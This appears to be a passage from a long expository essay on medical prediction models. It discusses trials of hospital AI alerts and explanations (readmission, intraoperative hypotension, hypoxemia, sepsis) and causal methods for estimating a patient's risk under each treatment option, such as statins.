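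All of those patients already had cardiovascular disease. Lowering lipoprotein(a) for a few years at that stage may do less than inheriting a low level, even if the particle helps cause the disease. The drug might also have an unknown harmful effect, or the particle might matter less than the genetic evidence suggested. The neutral result doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

### Predictors that are good targets

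Some strong predictors are worth treating. Randomized trials have shown that lowering LDL cholesterol prevents heart attacks, and that lowering high blood pressure prevents heart attacks and strokes. Genetic evidence is consistent with these trial results. Thomas and colleagues estimate that each additional 1 mmHg of systolic blood pressure raises the odds of coronary disease by 3.7%, or about 44% for 10 mmHg.

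The evidence for LDL is also consistent across different causes of a high level. Voight and colleagues tested ten variants that raise LDL, in or near different genes, and nine were significantly associated with more heart attacks. One variant might raise the risk through an effect unrelated to LDL, but it is much less likely that all nine do. The HDL variants were not as consistent.

Evidence from trials and genetics also justifies treating the blood pressure of the woman in the kidney example, at least to protect her heart. The seven-point bar for hypertension doesn't add to that evidence, and the case for treatment would be just as strong if the bar were shorter than a harmless marker's.

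Even with a good target, each drug needs its own evidence, because c differs from drug to drug. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter, but patients who took it were more likely to die.

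## Hospital tools that pair a prediction with a suggested action

The trials of torcetrapib and the heart-rhythm drugs each compared the drug with a placebo, so it was clear that the drug had caused the difference in outcomes. Hospital prediction software is harder to evaluate because it usually combines an alert that identifies a patient at risk, an explanation that lists the factors behind the prediction, and a protocol that sets out what staff should do. Better patient outcomes support acting on the explanation only if the explanation contributed to the improvement.

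### A readmission tool in Wisconsin

A Mayo Clinic hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin, tried a tool of this kind in 2018 and 2019 to reduce the number of patients readmitted within 30 days. Commercial software estimated each patient's risk of readmission from medical records and data on social circumstances. Early each morning, it produced a report on every high-risk patient that listed contributing risk factors and recommendations drawn from 26 possibilities, such as a referral to a dietitian or a plan for managing pain.

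Staff put a purple dot next to these patients' names on the ward whiteboard and discussed the recommendations at a daily meeting. Discharge planners also contacted doctors every day to go over them.

The evaluators compared six months with the tool to the same months a year earlier. They also looked at three similar nearby hospitals outside the pilot, in case readmissions were falling everywhere.

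| | November 2017 to April 2018 | November 2018 to April 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Crosse | 11.4% | 8.1% | −3.3 points |
| Comparison hospitals | 9.3% | 8.8% | −0.5 points |

The two changes differ by 2.8 percentage points, about a quarter of La Crosse's original rate, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation. But the hospital did not assign patients to the tool at random, and the evaluators acknowledged that other improvement projects may have contributed. La Crosse also started with a higher rate than the comparison hospitals, and a better year tends to follow an unusually bad one.

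Among patients the tool rated as high-risk, readmissions fell from 43% to 34%, while the rate for other patients did not change significantly. That would fit a tool that works by directing care to the right people, but the published figures are inconsistent. The tool flagged 611 of 2,460 hospital stays. If 34% of those led to a readmission, the overall rate would be at least 8.4%, but the published overall rate is 8.1%.

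Even if the tool caused the whole improvement, the evaluation can't show that the explanations contributed, because staff received the risk category, risk factors and recommendations together, along with the new daily discussions. Staff complained that the recommendations were often inappropriate and that very different patients got the same ones. The evaluators described the recommendations as basically a standard checklist. They thought the tool was most useful for identifying high-risk patients, which prompted the team to discuss them. If most patients received much the same advice, their individual risk factors can't have influenced their care very much.

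*An AI-driven clinical care pathway to reduce 30-day readmission* describes a simpler app for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. The app used four inputs to rank each patient's risk as a percentile, and patients then received care according to their scores. The readmission rate fell from 8.6% (73 of 847 admissions) to 6.2% (111 of 1,778), a relative fall of 28%, compared with 29% at La Crosse before subtracting the change at the other hospitals. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the one from La Crosse, and its later period includes the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people avoided hospitals. Still, it suggests that readmissions can fall this much after staff start using a tool that doesn't show them a list of contributing factors.

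### Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

Anesthesiologists have a comparable package for blood pressure, which several teams have tested in randomized trials. The Hypotension Prediction Index is a commercial score from 0 to 100 that warns when a patient's blood pressure is likely to fall too low during surgery. Too low usually means a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. According to *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, the software calculates the score from 23 features of the arterial pressure wave. In most of the trials, clinicians were to act when the score reached about 85.

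A second screen helps staff find the cause. Blood pressure depends approximately on three quantities:

mean arterial pressure ≈ heart rate × stroke volume × vascular resistance

The second screen includes estimates of stroke volume, which is the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat, and vascular resistance, which is higher when the blood vessels are tighter. It also includes an estimate of how much stroke volume varies as the patient breathes. *Year in Review 2025* gives the rules that one trial used to choose a treatment based on such measurements.

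| Finding | Likely problem | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke volume varies by 12% or more | Too little blood returning to the heart | Fluid, continued only if stroke volume rises by at least 10% |
| Fluid doesn't help and the heart's output is low | Weak pumping | An inotrope, which strengthens the heartbeat |
| Output is adequate but pressure is still 65 or lower | Relaxed blood vessels | A vasopressor, which tightens them |

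The second screen displays measurements of the patient. Unlike a SHAP chart, it doesn't show which features led to a particular warning, though it may look like an explanation of the alarm. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that the manufacturer has not disclosed the algorithm. Clinicians therefore can't see those features. The reasons for giving fluid or a vasopressor come from physiology, and staff can check within minutes whether the fluid worked.

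### Why the blood-pressure trials disagreed

*The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery* (Wijnberge, Schenk and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan for an early trial in Amsterdam that would randomly assign 60 patients to two groups. All would be connected to the device, but a cover would hide its screen in the control group. In the other group, the anesthesiologist would see both screens, follow a treatment flowchart and preferably respond to an alarm within two minutes.

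The main outcome combined the depth and duration of low pressure:

time-weighted average = (mmHg below 65 × minutes below 65) / minutes of surgery

For example, a pressure of 50 for five minutes of a two-hour operation gives 15 × 5 / 120 = 0.625 mmHg.

The index group had a median of 8.0 minutes of low blood pressure, compared with 32.7 minutes in the control group. The difference is large, but *Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* (2020), which reports the trial, describes its aim as testing the warning system together with diagnostic guidance and a treatment protocol, none of which the control group had. The plan also called for a researcher to be in the operating room throughout, which may have encouraged staff to follow the flowchart.

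A larger trial found no such benefit. *Hypotension Prediction Index software for management of hypotension* describes the plan to enroll 213 patients at two centers and show the index and the additional measurements only to clinicians treating one group. *Hypotension prediction index guided versus conventional goal directed therapy* reports that the display did not reduce the number or duration of low-pressure episodes. A later analysis that counted only episodes in which clinicians had intervened after an alarm found less low pressure with the index. This could mean that the response matters more than the display, but the clinicians chose when to intervene, so the comparison was no longer randomized.

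An alarm may do little without good guidance. In a randomized trial of 1,598 patients, staff received an extra visual alert and a pager message whenever systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg. The alarms did not reduce low blood pressure or shorten hospital stays, perhaps because they came only after the pressure had dropped.

*Hypotension prediction index guided versus conventional goal directed therapy* reports a trial in chest surgery that tested the index separately from the treatment protocol. Both groups received goal-directed therapy, which aims for set targets for blood flow and pressure, but only one group had the index. That group had fewer and shorter episodes of low blood pressure. This is better evidence for the index than the Amsterdam result because a treatment plan alone can't explain the difference.

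It still doesn't show that the algorithm predicts anything the ordinary monitor doesn't. The same article discusses a critique by Enevoldsen and colleagues of how the index's developers selected their data. The developers compared moments shortly before low pressure with moments when the pressure was comfortable, above 75 mmHg. They left out moments when it was, say, 70 and fell no further. In data selected this way, a reading of 70 is always followed by low pressure, so a basic alarm set at 75 would never be wrong when it sounded. The index could therefore reach its reported sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 87% largely by tracking the current blood pressure.

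If so, the index's main effect may be to make staff treat patients earlier. In the trial reported in *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension*, doctors treated 30 patients when the index rose above 85 and another 30 when mean pressure fell below 65 mmHg. The median time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.02 mmHg with the index and 0.37 mmHg without it. But doctors treated the control group only once pressure was too low, so some difference was almost guaranteed. A fairer comparison would have been an alarm at a pressure of about 75 mmHg, which needs no machine learning.

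### From higher blood pressure to better outcomes

Low blood pressure during surgery predicts kidney injury, heart damage and death, but how much of this harm it causes is uncertain. Most trials of the index measure only whether treatment changes blood pressure, not whether patients do better.

The treatments have side effects. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* reports a trial with data on 99 patients in which the index group had less hypotension but more hypertension, and received higher doses of phenylephrine, a vasopressor. Vasopressors tighten the blood vessels, which can raise blood pressure without improving the blood supply to every organ.

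Results for organ injury are mixed. In a pilot trial, *Proactive Management of Intraoperative Hypotension Reduces Biomarkers of Organ Injury*, patients treated with the index and an algorithm had lower levels of organ damage markers. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial of 150 patients having lung surgery. The index group again had less hypotension, but 5 of its 75 patients (6.7%) developed acute kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 (4.2%) in the control group, and markers of kidney stress did not differ between the groups. With only eight cases, the trial could easily have missed a benefit or a harm.

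### Explaining the risk of low oxygen

Prescience, a system from the University of Washington, estimates a patient's risk of hypoxemia (blood oxygen saturation falling to 92% or lower) during surgery and explains its predictions. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues trained and tested it on 53,126 procedures at two hospitals (*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, 2017).

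The display breaks down the risk into factors that multiply together. In one example, a patient's odds of hypoxemia in the next five minutes were 2.4 times the typical odds:

0.75 (normal pulse) × 1.4 (low tidal volume) × 1.9 (high body mass index) × 1.2 (everything else) ≈ 2.4

An anesthesiologist can often increase tidal volume, the amount of gas in each breath, by adjusting the ventilator, but can't change the patient's weight during the operation. The team saw this as the main advantage of explaining the risk. The University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) quotes the claim that the explanation "enables the doctor to make better treatment decisions."

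The evaluation measured risk estimates, not treatment decisions. Five anesthesiologists watched replays of recorded surgeries and estimated the risk of hypoxemia, either before the operation (198 cases) or for the next five minutes (523 cases). Each had help from Prescience in about half of the cases. The table gives the AUC of the estimates.

| | Before surgery | Next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
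| Anesthesiologists without help | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anesthesiologists with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience without anesthesiologists | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The doctors clearly predicted better with help, but they always saw the risk estimate and the explanation together. A doctor who ignored the explanation and copied the estimate would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, better than the group did. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the anesthesiologists departed from the system's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. One of the better reasons for having explanations is to help doctors recognize the system's mistakes, and these explanations evidently didn't enable the anesthesiologists to do so.

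Lundberg and colleagues estimated that Prescience could help doctors anticipate 2.4 million more hypoxemia episodes a year in the United States. They suggested that a large portion of these may be preventable because drugs and settings under the anesthesiologist's control account for 20% of the risk prediction. But that percentage describes how much the model relies on these factors, not how much hypoxemia doctors could prevent by changing them.

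Their own results illustrate the difference. Predicted risk was higher when patients were breathing low concentrations of oxygen, as expected, but it also rose at high concentrations. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that confounding could explain this. Anesthesiologists turn up the oxygen when they are worried about a patient, so a high setting is partly a sign of trouble. Doctors fully control the setting, but turning it down in response to the chart could cause the problem that the system predicts.

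### Sepsis treatment with and without an explanation

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) compared clinicians' treatment decisions when they saw a recommendation alone and when they saw the same kind of recommendation with an explanation. Twenty-four intensive care clinicians worked through four sepsis cases on a computer, using data from real hospital records. For each patient, they decided whether to start, increase, reduce or stop fluids and vasopressors, or leave them unchanged.

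The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a model that sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for each group. Participants made the first decision without AI. They then saw a recommendation as text, one with a SHAP chart, and finally one with a ranking of alternative treatments.

On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with text alone, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with either version. Without any recommendation, their decisions had matched the AI's 33% of the time.

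The study could have missed a moderate effect of explanations on treatment because it included only 24 decisions for each version. The order of the versions was also fixed, so clinicians had more practice with the AI by the time they saw the chart. Nobody knows which treatments were best, and Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the AI disagreed with what most clinicians had done, so more agreement with the AI would not necessarily have meant better care.

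This may be partly because the chart showed which features had placed the patient in one of the 750 groups, not why the recommended treatment should help that group. One clinician asked why a low value for blood urea nitrogen would be a reason to start fluids and not vasopressors, and rejected the recommendation. The chart didn't contain the answer, although its format gave the impression that it might. The higher ratings are a little worrying, since the chart made the AI seem more useful without adding any evidence that its advice was good.

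Half of the participants accepted some parts of the AI's recommendations and rejected others. For example, a clinician might agree to a vasopressor but give some fluid first. The AI never visibly influenced seven others. Eleven participants said they would want more information from the bedside, such as from an ultrasound or from raising the patient's legs to see whether the heart responds to extra blood.

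Most research on predicting sepsis outcomes doesn't examine what clinicians do with the predictions. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* reviewed 75 studies, 64 of which included explanations, but few of those linked the explanations to treatment decisions, clinicians' behavior or use in practice. Only three of the 75 included a prospective evaluation. The review concludes that explainability "should not be equated with actionability."

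### A flagged factor as a reason to check

Wang and colleagues make a good case for showing clinicians the contributing factors anyway. They argue that a bare probability of 78% that a patient's blood pressure will drop gives an anesthesiologist no indication of where to look. A list of factors offers some starting points, which they describe as directions for clinical reasoning, not treatment directives. The doctor then checks the patient and bases any treatment on the result and on the findings of other research.

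This works well for low tidal volume. If Prescience flags it, the anesthesiologist can look for a leak, a blocked tube or a badly set ventilator. Each has a known remedy, and it doesn't matter whether the factor of 1.4 accurately estimates a causal effect. Likewise, the doctor in the kidney example could respond to the long bar for insulin by checking how well the woman's diabetes is controlled.

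Wang and colleagues describe a model, based on 20,309 patients, that predicts low blood pressure after the start of anesthesia. Propofol dose and beta-blocker use were among its strongest predictors. Propofol, an anesthetic, is known to lower blood pressure, so reconsidering the dose is reasonable. Beta-blockers also lower blood pressure, but stopping them suddenly before surgery can strain the heart. The chart of predictors presents both drugs in the same way, so a doctor needs outside knowledge to handle them differently.

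Investigating every flagged factor also leaves staff less time for other patients, and a list of five factors may distract them from a sixth that the model's data don't include. If an experienced doctor would have examined the same things after a simple alert, the list adds nothing. It might be more useful to a junior doctor, or for an unusual patient. A trial could measure how staff respond to these lists.

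### A trial that would separate the parts

Wang and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2026 and found no prospective trial in anesthesia that compared AI plus an explanation with AI alone. Of the studies described here, the sepsis experiment comes closest to such a trial, but it involved no patients under the participants' care and couldn't measure outcomes.

A suitable trial would need at least five groups.

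| Group | Alert | Explanation | Treatment protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | No | No | No |
| Alert only | Yes | No | No |
| Alert and explanation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alert and protocol | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full package | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing "alert only" with usual care measures the effect of the alert, and comparing "alert and explanation" with "alert only" measures the effect of adding the explanation. Comparing the full package with "alert and protocol" would show whether an explanation still helps when staff already have instructions. The Amsterdam trial instead compared a package with usual care.

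A sixth group could receive the alert with a checklist of common problems that is the same for every patient. If this group did as well as the group with individual explanations, the benefit would come from prompting staff to think through possible causes, not from the model's ranking. The experience at La Crosse makes this quite plausible.

Trials with more than two groups are feasible. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* describes a trial at a German hospital that randomly assigned patients having major facial surgery to usual care, goal-directed therapy alone, or goal-directed therapy guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index. This design separates the effect of the index from that of the protocol, but it doesn't test an explanation, and the planned groups had only 25 patients each.

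A trial that measured patients' outcomes would have to be far larger. If an alert alone reduced readmissions to 9% and adding an explanation reduced them to 8%, a trial would need about 12,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. La Crosse had 2,460 hospital stays in six months, so this comparison alone would take it about five years. The trial would probably also have to randomize whole wards or hospitals, because doctors who had seen explanations for some patients might start looking for the same factors in others. Randomizing by ward or hospital would increase the number of patients needed.

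Treatment decisions would be quicker to study. Researchers could record which tests and treatments staff ordered after each alert, and independent experts who didn't know the patient's group could judge whether other evidence supported those orders. Such a trial could detect the mistake discussed here, such as doctors who saw the chart being more likely to stop a useful drug because it had a long bar. It could also detect the benefits that defenders of explanations expect, such as finding a leaking breathing tube sooner. An average count of changed treatments would not be enough, because both effects could occur together and the count would not distinguish them.

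## Estimating a patient's risk under each treatment option

None of the hospital tools in those studies gave staff both the patient's risk with a treatment and the risk without it, which are the numbers they would most want when choosing a treatment. Researchers have worked on estimating these risks mainly for cardiovascular disease. Statins are a good example because randomized trials have measured how much they reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

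### What a QRISK3 score leaves out

Doctors in the UK use QRISK3 to help decide whom to offer a statin. The model estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, and UK guidelines recommend a statin at 10% or more. In *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017) built the model from the records of 7.89 million people aged 25 to 84 who had neither cardiovascular disease nor a statin prescription at the start.

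Ideally, the doctor would compare that limit with the patient's risk if she never took a statin. But some people in the data started taking statins during follow-up, and van Geloven and colleagues point out that the developers ignored this. QRISK3 therefore estimates risk under current care.

Suppose that 10.5% of a group of similar people would develop cardiovascular disease if none of them took a statin. If 30% of them start one soon after their first visit, and it cuts their risk by a quarter, the risk for the whole group is

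0.7 × 10.5% + 0.3 × 7.9% = 9.7%

The next patient of this kind gets a score of 9.7%, which is below the limit, so her doctor doesn't offer her a statin. Her risk without a statin is above the limit, but her score is lower partly because doctors gave statins to people like her.

### Prediction under interventions

Let A be the treatment a patient receives, a one of the options, and Y(a) the outcome she would have under that option. A prediction under interventions estimates

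E[Y(a) | X = x]

for each option being considered, where x stands for her features. In Pearl's notation, this is E[Y | do(A=a), X=x]. An ordinary model with a field for the treatment estimates something else:

E[Y | A = a, X = x]

This is the average outcome of similar patients who happened to receive option a. The two quantities agree under three conditions, which Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, state formally:

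- There is no unmeasured confounding given X. Among patients with the same features, those who received option a would have fared no differently under it, on average, from those who didn't receive it.
- Every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each option, so P(A=a | X=x) is above zero.
- The treatment is well defined, so a patient who received option a had the outcome Y(a).

The argument then takes two steps:

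E[Y(a) | X=x] = E[Y(a) | A=a, X=x] = E[Y | A=a, X=x]

The first step assumes no confounding, and the second assumes that the treatment is well defined. The remaining condition ensures that there are patients to average over.

Each condition fails in one of the earlier examples. PREDICT lacked an important confounder, a past diagnosis of hypertension. In the invented insulin records, every patient with diabetes received insulin. "Losing weight" isn't a well-defined treatment, because it could result from a diet or an undiagnosed cancer.

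Developers need data on the confounders, but the doctor's tool doesn't have to include them all. Boyer and colleagues write X* for the smaller set of features available in the clinic and average over the rest:

E[Y(a) | X*] = E[ E[Y | A=a, X] | X* ]

In the invented heart attack example, a drug lowered risk from 20% to 15% in severe disease and from 4% to 3% in mild disease. Suppose the developers know each patient's severity but the doctor's tool has no field for it. With equal numbers of severe and mild patients, the formula gives a risk of 12% without the drug and 9% with it. A model trained without severity would give 6.9% without the drug and 13.7% with it.

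### Multiplying an untreated risk by a trial's effect

*A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) found two broad approaches. Developers can add effects from randomized trials to a prediction model, or they can estimate both the risks and the effects from observational data.

The simplest version of the first approach is

risk with treatment = risk without treatment × relative risk

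If a patient's ten-year risk without a statin is 12%, and trials show that statins reduce risk by a quarter, her risk on a statin is 12% × 0.75 = 9%. That is a reduction of 3 percentage points, so doctors would have to treat about 33 people like her (1 / 0.03) to prevent one event.

Real figures are similar. *External validation of the QLifetime cardiovascular risk prediction tool* reports that 11.9% of women with a QRISK3 score of at least 10% had a cardiovascular event, and estimates that doctors would need to treat 34 of these women to prevent one event. For men, the figures were 10.8% and 37.

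For someone with an untreated risk of 4%, the same drug would lower the risk to 3%, and doctors would have to treat 100 such people to prevent one event. The side effects might be just as common as in the first patient. An ordinary prediction helps to show who has more to gain from the drug, although the evidence that statins work comes from trials.

The calculation assumes the relative effect is the same for everyone. *Effectiveness of Statins for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* cites several analyses of trial data that found similar relative effects in people at low and medium risk, which supports the assumption for statins. The assumption may still be wrong for an individual. If the first patient's true relative risk were 0.85, her risk would fall only to 10.2%, and the number needed to treat would rise from 33 to 56.

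The starting figure also has to be the risk *without* treatment, which QRISK3 doesn't provide. Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, estimated it from the records of 1,678,727 people in England, of whom 237,806 started a statin during follow-up. In simplified form, their model is

rate of new disease at time t = h₀(t) × exp(βx) × 0.75^S(t)

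where h₀(t) is a baseline rate and βx is a weighted sum of the patient's features. S(t) is 0 until the person starts a statin and 1 afterward. Setting S to 0 for all ten years gives the untreated risk.

Xu and colleagues took the 0.75 from trials, because confounding by indication could have made statins look harmful in the records.

| Average ten-year risk at age 65 | Ignoring later statin use | Without statins |
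|---|---|---|
| Men | 17.3% | 18.5% |
| Women | 9.9% | 10.4% |

For women of 65, the correction moved the average risk across the 10% limit. But few people in the whole population crossed it, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the correction had a limited impact on treatment decisions. Only about 14% of people had started a statin, and statins prevent about a quarter of events. The correction would presumably matter much more in the pneumonia data, where every patient received hospital care.

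### One patient, several treatments

A Manchester team extended this approach to several treatments and repeated visits in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, using the records of 4 million people in the UK. The paper's example patient, Jane, is a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, a systolic blood pressure of 140 and a body mass index of 30. The team first compared ways of estimating her ten-year risk with and without blood-pressure drugs.

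| Model | Without the drugs | With the drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction model | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| Drug effect fixed from trials | 17.3% | 12.8% |
| The same model, after treatment has lowered her pressure to 120 | 15.0% | 11.1% |
| Drug effect fixed from trials, using her pressure before treatment | 17.5% | 13.0% |

The ordinary model makes the same mistake as PREDICT. Setting the drug's effect to the value found in trials corrects its direction but creates a problem at the next visit. Most of the drug's benefit comes from lowering blood pressure, and the trial effect already includes that benefit. When the doctor enters the lower blood pressure three months later, the model counts that benefit again, and Jane's estimated risk on the drug falls from 12.8% to 11.1% because of the double counting. Entering her pre-treatment blood pressure instead keeps the estimates consistent.

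That solution becomes impractical when several treatments affect several measurements. The team's final model therefore has two parts. An ordinary prediction model estimates Jane's risk if her current treatment continues. A causal part then adjusts this estimate for changes in blood pressure, body mass index and non-HDL cholesterol, using effects from published reviews.

| Option for Jane | Estimated ten-year risk |
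|---|---|
| No change | 16.9% |
| Diet that lowers her body mass index by 5 | 15.2% |
| Blood-pressure drugs that lower her pressure to 130 | 13.5% |
| Statin | 12.6% |
| Healthy levels of all three risk factors | 6.2% |

This is much closer to what a doctor needs than a feature ranking, because it compares actions and shows the size of each benefit. On these estimates, treating 24 people like Jane with a statin would prevent one event.

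The percentages are less exact than they look because the model uses each published effect as a single number and leaves out its uncertainty. Trials also usually report an average hazard ratio for a mixed group of patients, while the model needs the ratio among people with the same features. The two ratios can differ even if the drug works equally well in everyone, because averaging over people with different risks can change the hazard ratio. The team acknowledges that many of the effects it used could have this bias.

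### Emulating a trial in medical records

Developers who take the second approach estimate the risks under treatment from observational records. They first design the trial they would ideally run, and then imitate it as closely as the data allow. For the risk without statins, the steps are roughly these:

1. Write a protocol that specifies who is eligible, the treatment options, the outcome and the length of follow-up.
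2. Find people in the records who meet the criteria, and start the clock when a doctor would decide about treatment.
3. Follow each person who isn't taking a statin, and stop counting them in this group if they start one.
4. Give more weight to the people who remain if they resemble those who left.
5. Fit the prediction model to the weighted data.

Starting follow-up at the wrong time can create a false appearance of benefit. Suppose an analyst follows patients from their first visit and labels everyone who ever took a statin as a user. A woman who started in the third year must have survived the first two, so counting those years as statin use makes statins look more protective than they are. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

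*Cardiovascular outcomes and safety associated with statin therapy for primary prevention* describes one way to choose when follow-up starts. The researchers used Hong Kong health records to emulate a sequence of trials, checking for each month from January 2009 to December 2015 which patients with type 2 diabetes met the eligibility criteria.

The weighting in step 4 corrects for the reasons that people start treatment. In the heart attack example, 20% of the 1,000 severe patients and 90% of the 1,000 mild patients didn't receive the drug. Each untreated severe patient therefore has to stand for 5 people (1 / 0.2), and each untreated mild patient for about 1.1 (1 / 0.9). The untreated patients had 40 and 36 heart attacks, so the weighted risk is

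(40 / 0.2 + 36 / 0.9) / 2,000 = 240 / 2,000 = 12%

This is the correct risk without the drug, whereas the unweighted risk was 6.9%.

If people can start treatment later, the analyst repeats the calculation for each period. Someone with an 80% chance of remaining untreated in the first period and a 50% chance in the second has a weight of 1 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5. These chances should reflect what doctors knew at the time, such as a patient's new cholesterol result.

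Boyer and colleagues applied this approach to data from an American study that began in 2000. They emulated a trial in which nobody took statins for ten years. Of the 4,149 eligible people, 288 had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary disease. The prediction model used standard features such as age, smoking and blood pressure, and the researchers weighted people by their chance of remaining off statins.

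An ordinary model with the same features generally underestimated the risk without statins, while the weighted model was better calibrated. One limitation is that the researchers didn't know exactly when people had started statins, so they picked a random month between two examinations.

Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, found a similar error in a much larger data set of 2,974,812 UK patients, even though only 5.7% had started a statin. Among people who never started one, the ordinary model underestimated the odds of disease by about 12%. The error nearly disappeared when the researchers accounted for later statin use.

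The choice of method can matter more than these corrections. *Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) applied several methods to PREDICT's New Zealand data. Among people with high blood pressure, the median five-year risk was 4.9%. Lowering their blood pressure would reduce it to 3.2% under one causal method and 4.5% under another. Doctors would have to treat roughly 59 people to prevent one event on the first estimate, and 250 on the second.

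### Testing predictions when half the outcomes are missing

Researchers test an ordinary model by comparing its predictions with what happened. But if Jane takes a statin, nobody can observe what would have happened to her without it. Researchers have to test estimates of her untreated risk on other people, and those who never took a statin may differ from her.

Weighting can help here too. Boyer and colleagues measure a model's error among people who followed the option in question, and weight each person as before:

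error under option a = average of [ 1(A=a) / P(A=a | X) ] × (Y − prediction)²

The term 1(A=a) is 1 for people who followed the option and 0 for everyone else. A simulation compared an ordinary model with one fitted to weighted data. On the usual test, the ordinary model had the lower average squared error, 2.9 against 5.5. But in a population where nobody received treatment, the true error was 3.6 for the ordinary model and 1.0 for the weighted one, so the usual test had ranked them wrongly. The weighted test recovered the true errors.

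A second method predicts how large the model's error would be for each kind of patient under the option, then averages these predictions over all patients. A "doubly robust" method combines this with weighting and is accurate in large samples if either of its two supporting models is correct. The results for the statin data were as follows.

| Test (average squared error, lower is better) | Ordinary model | Weighted model |
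|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| Predicted errors | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 |

The weighted model did better on every corrected test, but its advantage was small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. The three corrected tests should also have given similar results, and Boyer and colleagues take their disagreement as a sign that at least one of the supporting models was wrong.

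Xu and colleagues and the Manchester team instead reconstructed the missing outcomes. Suppose a man starts a statin after four years and has a heart attack after eight. If the drug lowers a constant rate of heart attacks by a quarter, his four years on it carry as much risk as three years without it. The researchers would count his heart attack as happening after seven years. This method uses everyone's data, but it is partly circular, because the same trial estimate of the drug's effect is used both to build the model and to test it.

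The Manchester team also tried weighting as a more independent check, but it failed. A few people received extreme weights, which reduced the effective sample to a small fraction of the 4 million. The estimated treatment effects were also in the wrong direction, which suggests that confounding remained. Evidently, even a very large data set doesn't guarantee that a causal prediction can be tested.

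Data from a randomized trial would make these predictions easier to test. Researchers could compare predicted untreated risks with outcomes in the placebo group, and predicted treated risks with outcomes in the drug group. But trials are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see, and some participants stop taking the drug.

### The case for starting with the decision

Van Geloven and colleagues argue that a model meant to inform treatment must estimate the patient's risk under each option the doctor is considering. Before choosing the data, developers should define those options, the patients who face the decision, and when they face it. They should also choose the confounders separately from the predictors, because a feature can be necessary for one purpose and useless for the other.

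They prefer giving doctors the patient's risk with and without treatment, instead of only the difference between the two. A patient whose untreated risk is very low may not need the drug even if it works well, and one whose outlook is poor even with treatment may decide against it. A difference of 3 percentage points could mean a fall from 12% to 9% or from 90% to 87%, and patients could reasonably choose differently in the two cases.

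*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) treats the model itself as an intervention on patients, because a hospital introduces a model to change what staff do. It advises developers to start with the patient outcome they hope to improve and work backward to the task, the data and the tests. If the software recommends treatments, its task is causal, and developers should use causal methods to build it.

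One of their examples shows how an accurate model can fail to serve its purpose. AI may be able to detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, which is much cheaper than the ultrasound scan doctors use for diagnosis. Developers can train and test such a model only on patients who had both tests. If a hospital runs the model only after a doctor has ordered a scan, it may prevent some unnecessary scans, but it won't find the patients whom doctors overlook. If the hospital runs it on everyone who has an electrocardiogram, the prevalence of the disease will differ from that in the test data, and the model may not be as accurate as it was in testing.

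Joshi and colleagues recommend testing a model in several stages. In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients but staff don't see its output. In one such trial, a model for kidney obstruction in infants performed worse on new patients, partly because their ages differed from those in the original data. Researchers can also use past records to estimate how patients would have fared if doctors had followed the model. The last stage is a prospective trial, ideally randomized, that measures patients' outcomes.

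This last stage is still necessary even with a good estimate of a statin's effect, because doctors might ignore the estimate or patients might decline the drug. Van Geloven and colleagues likewise wrote in their preprint that researchers should ultimately run a randomized trial comparing hospitals that use a model with hospitals that don't.

### Data, assumptions and one model per decision

These methods need more data than ordinary prediction does. Developers must know when each patient started and stopped treatment, and what the doctor knew at the time. Records often include prescriptions, but the Manchester team notes that most routine data don't show who changed their diet or began to exercise.

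Researchers also can't confirm from the records that there is no unmeasured confounding. They can check whether their results agree with a randomized trial, as Boyer and colleagues did in earlier work with the same American data. They can also calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. But if doctors prescribed statins partly because a patient looked unwell, and nobody recorded this, the weights can't correct for it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they recommend rest on assumptions that may not hold, and that their approach takes more time and money.

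This objection applies less to models whose treatment effects come from randomized trials, because randomization addresses the confounding. Using these models instead requires assuming that the effect in the trial applies to the doctor's patients.

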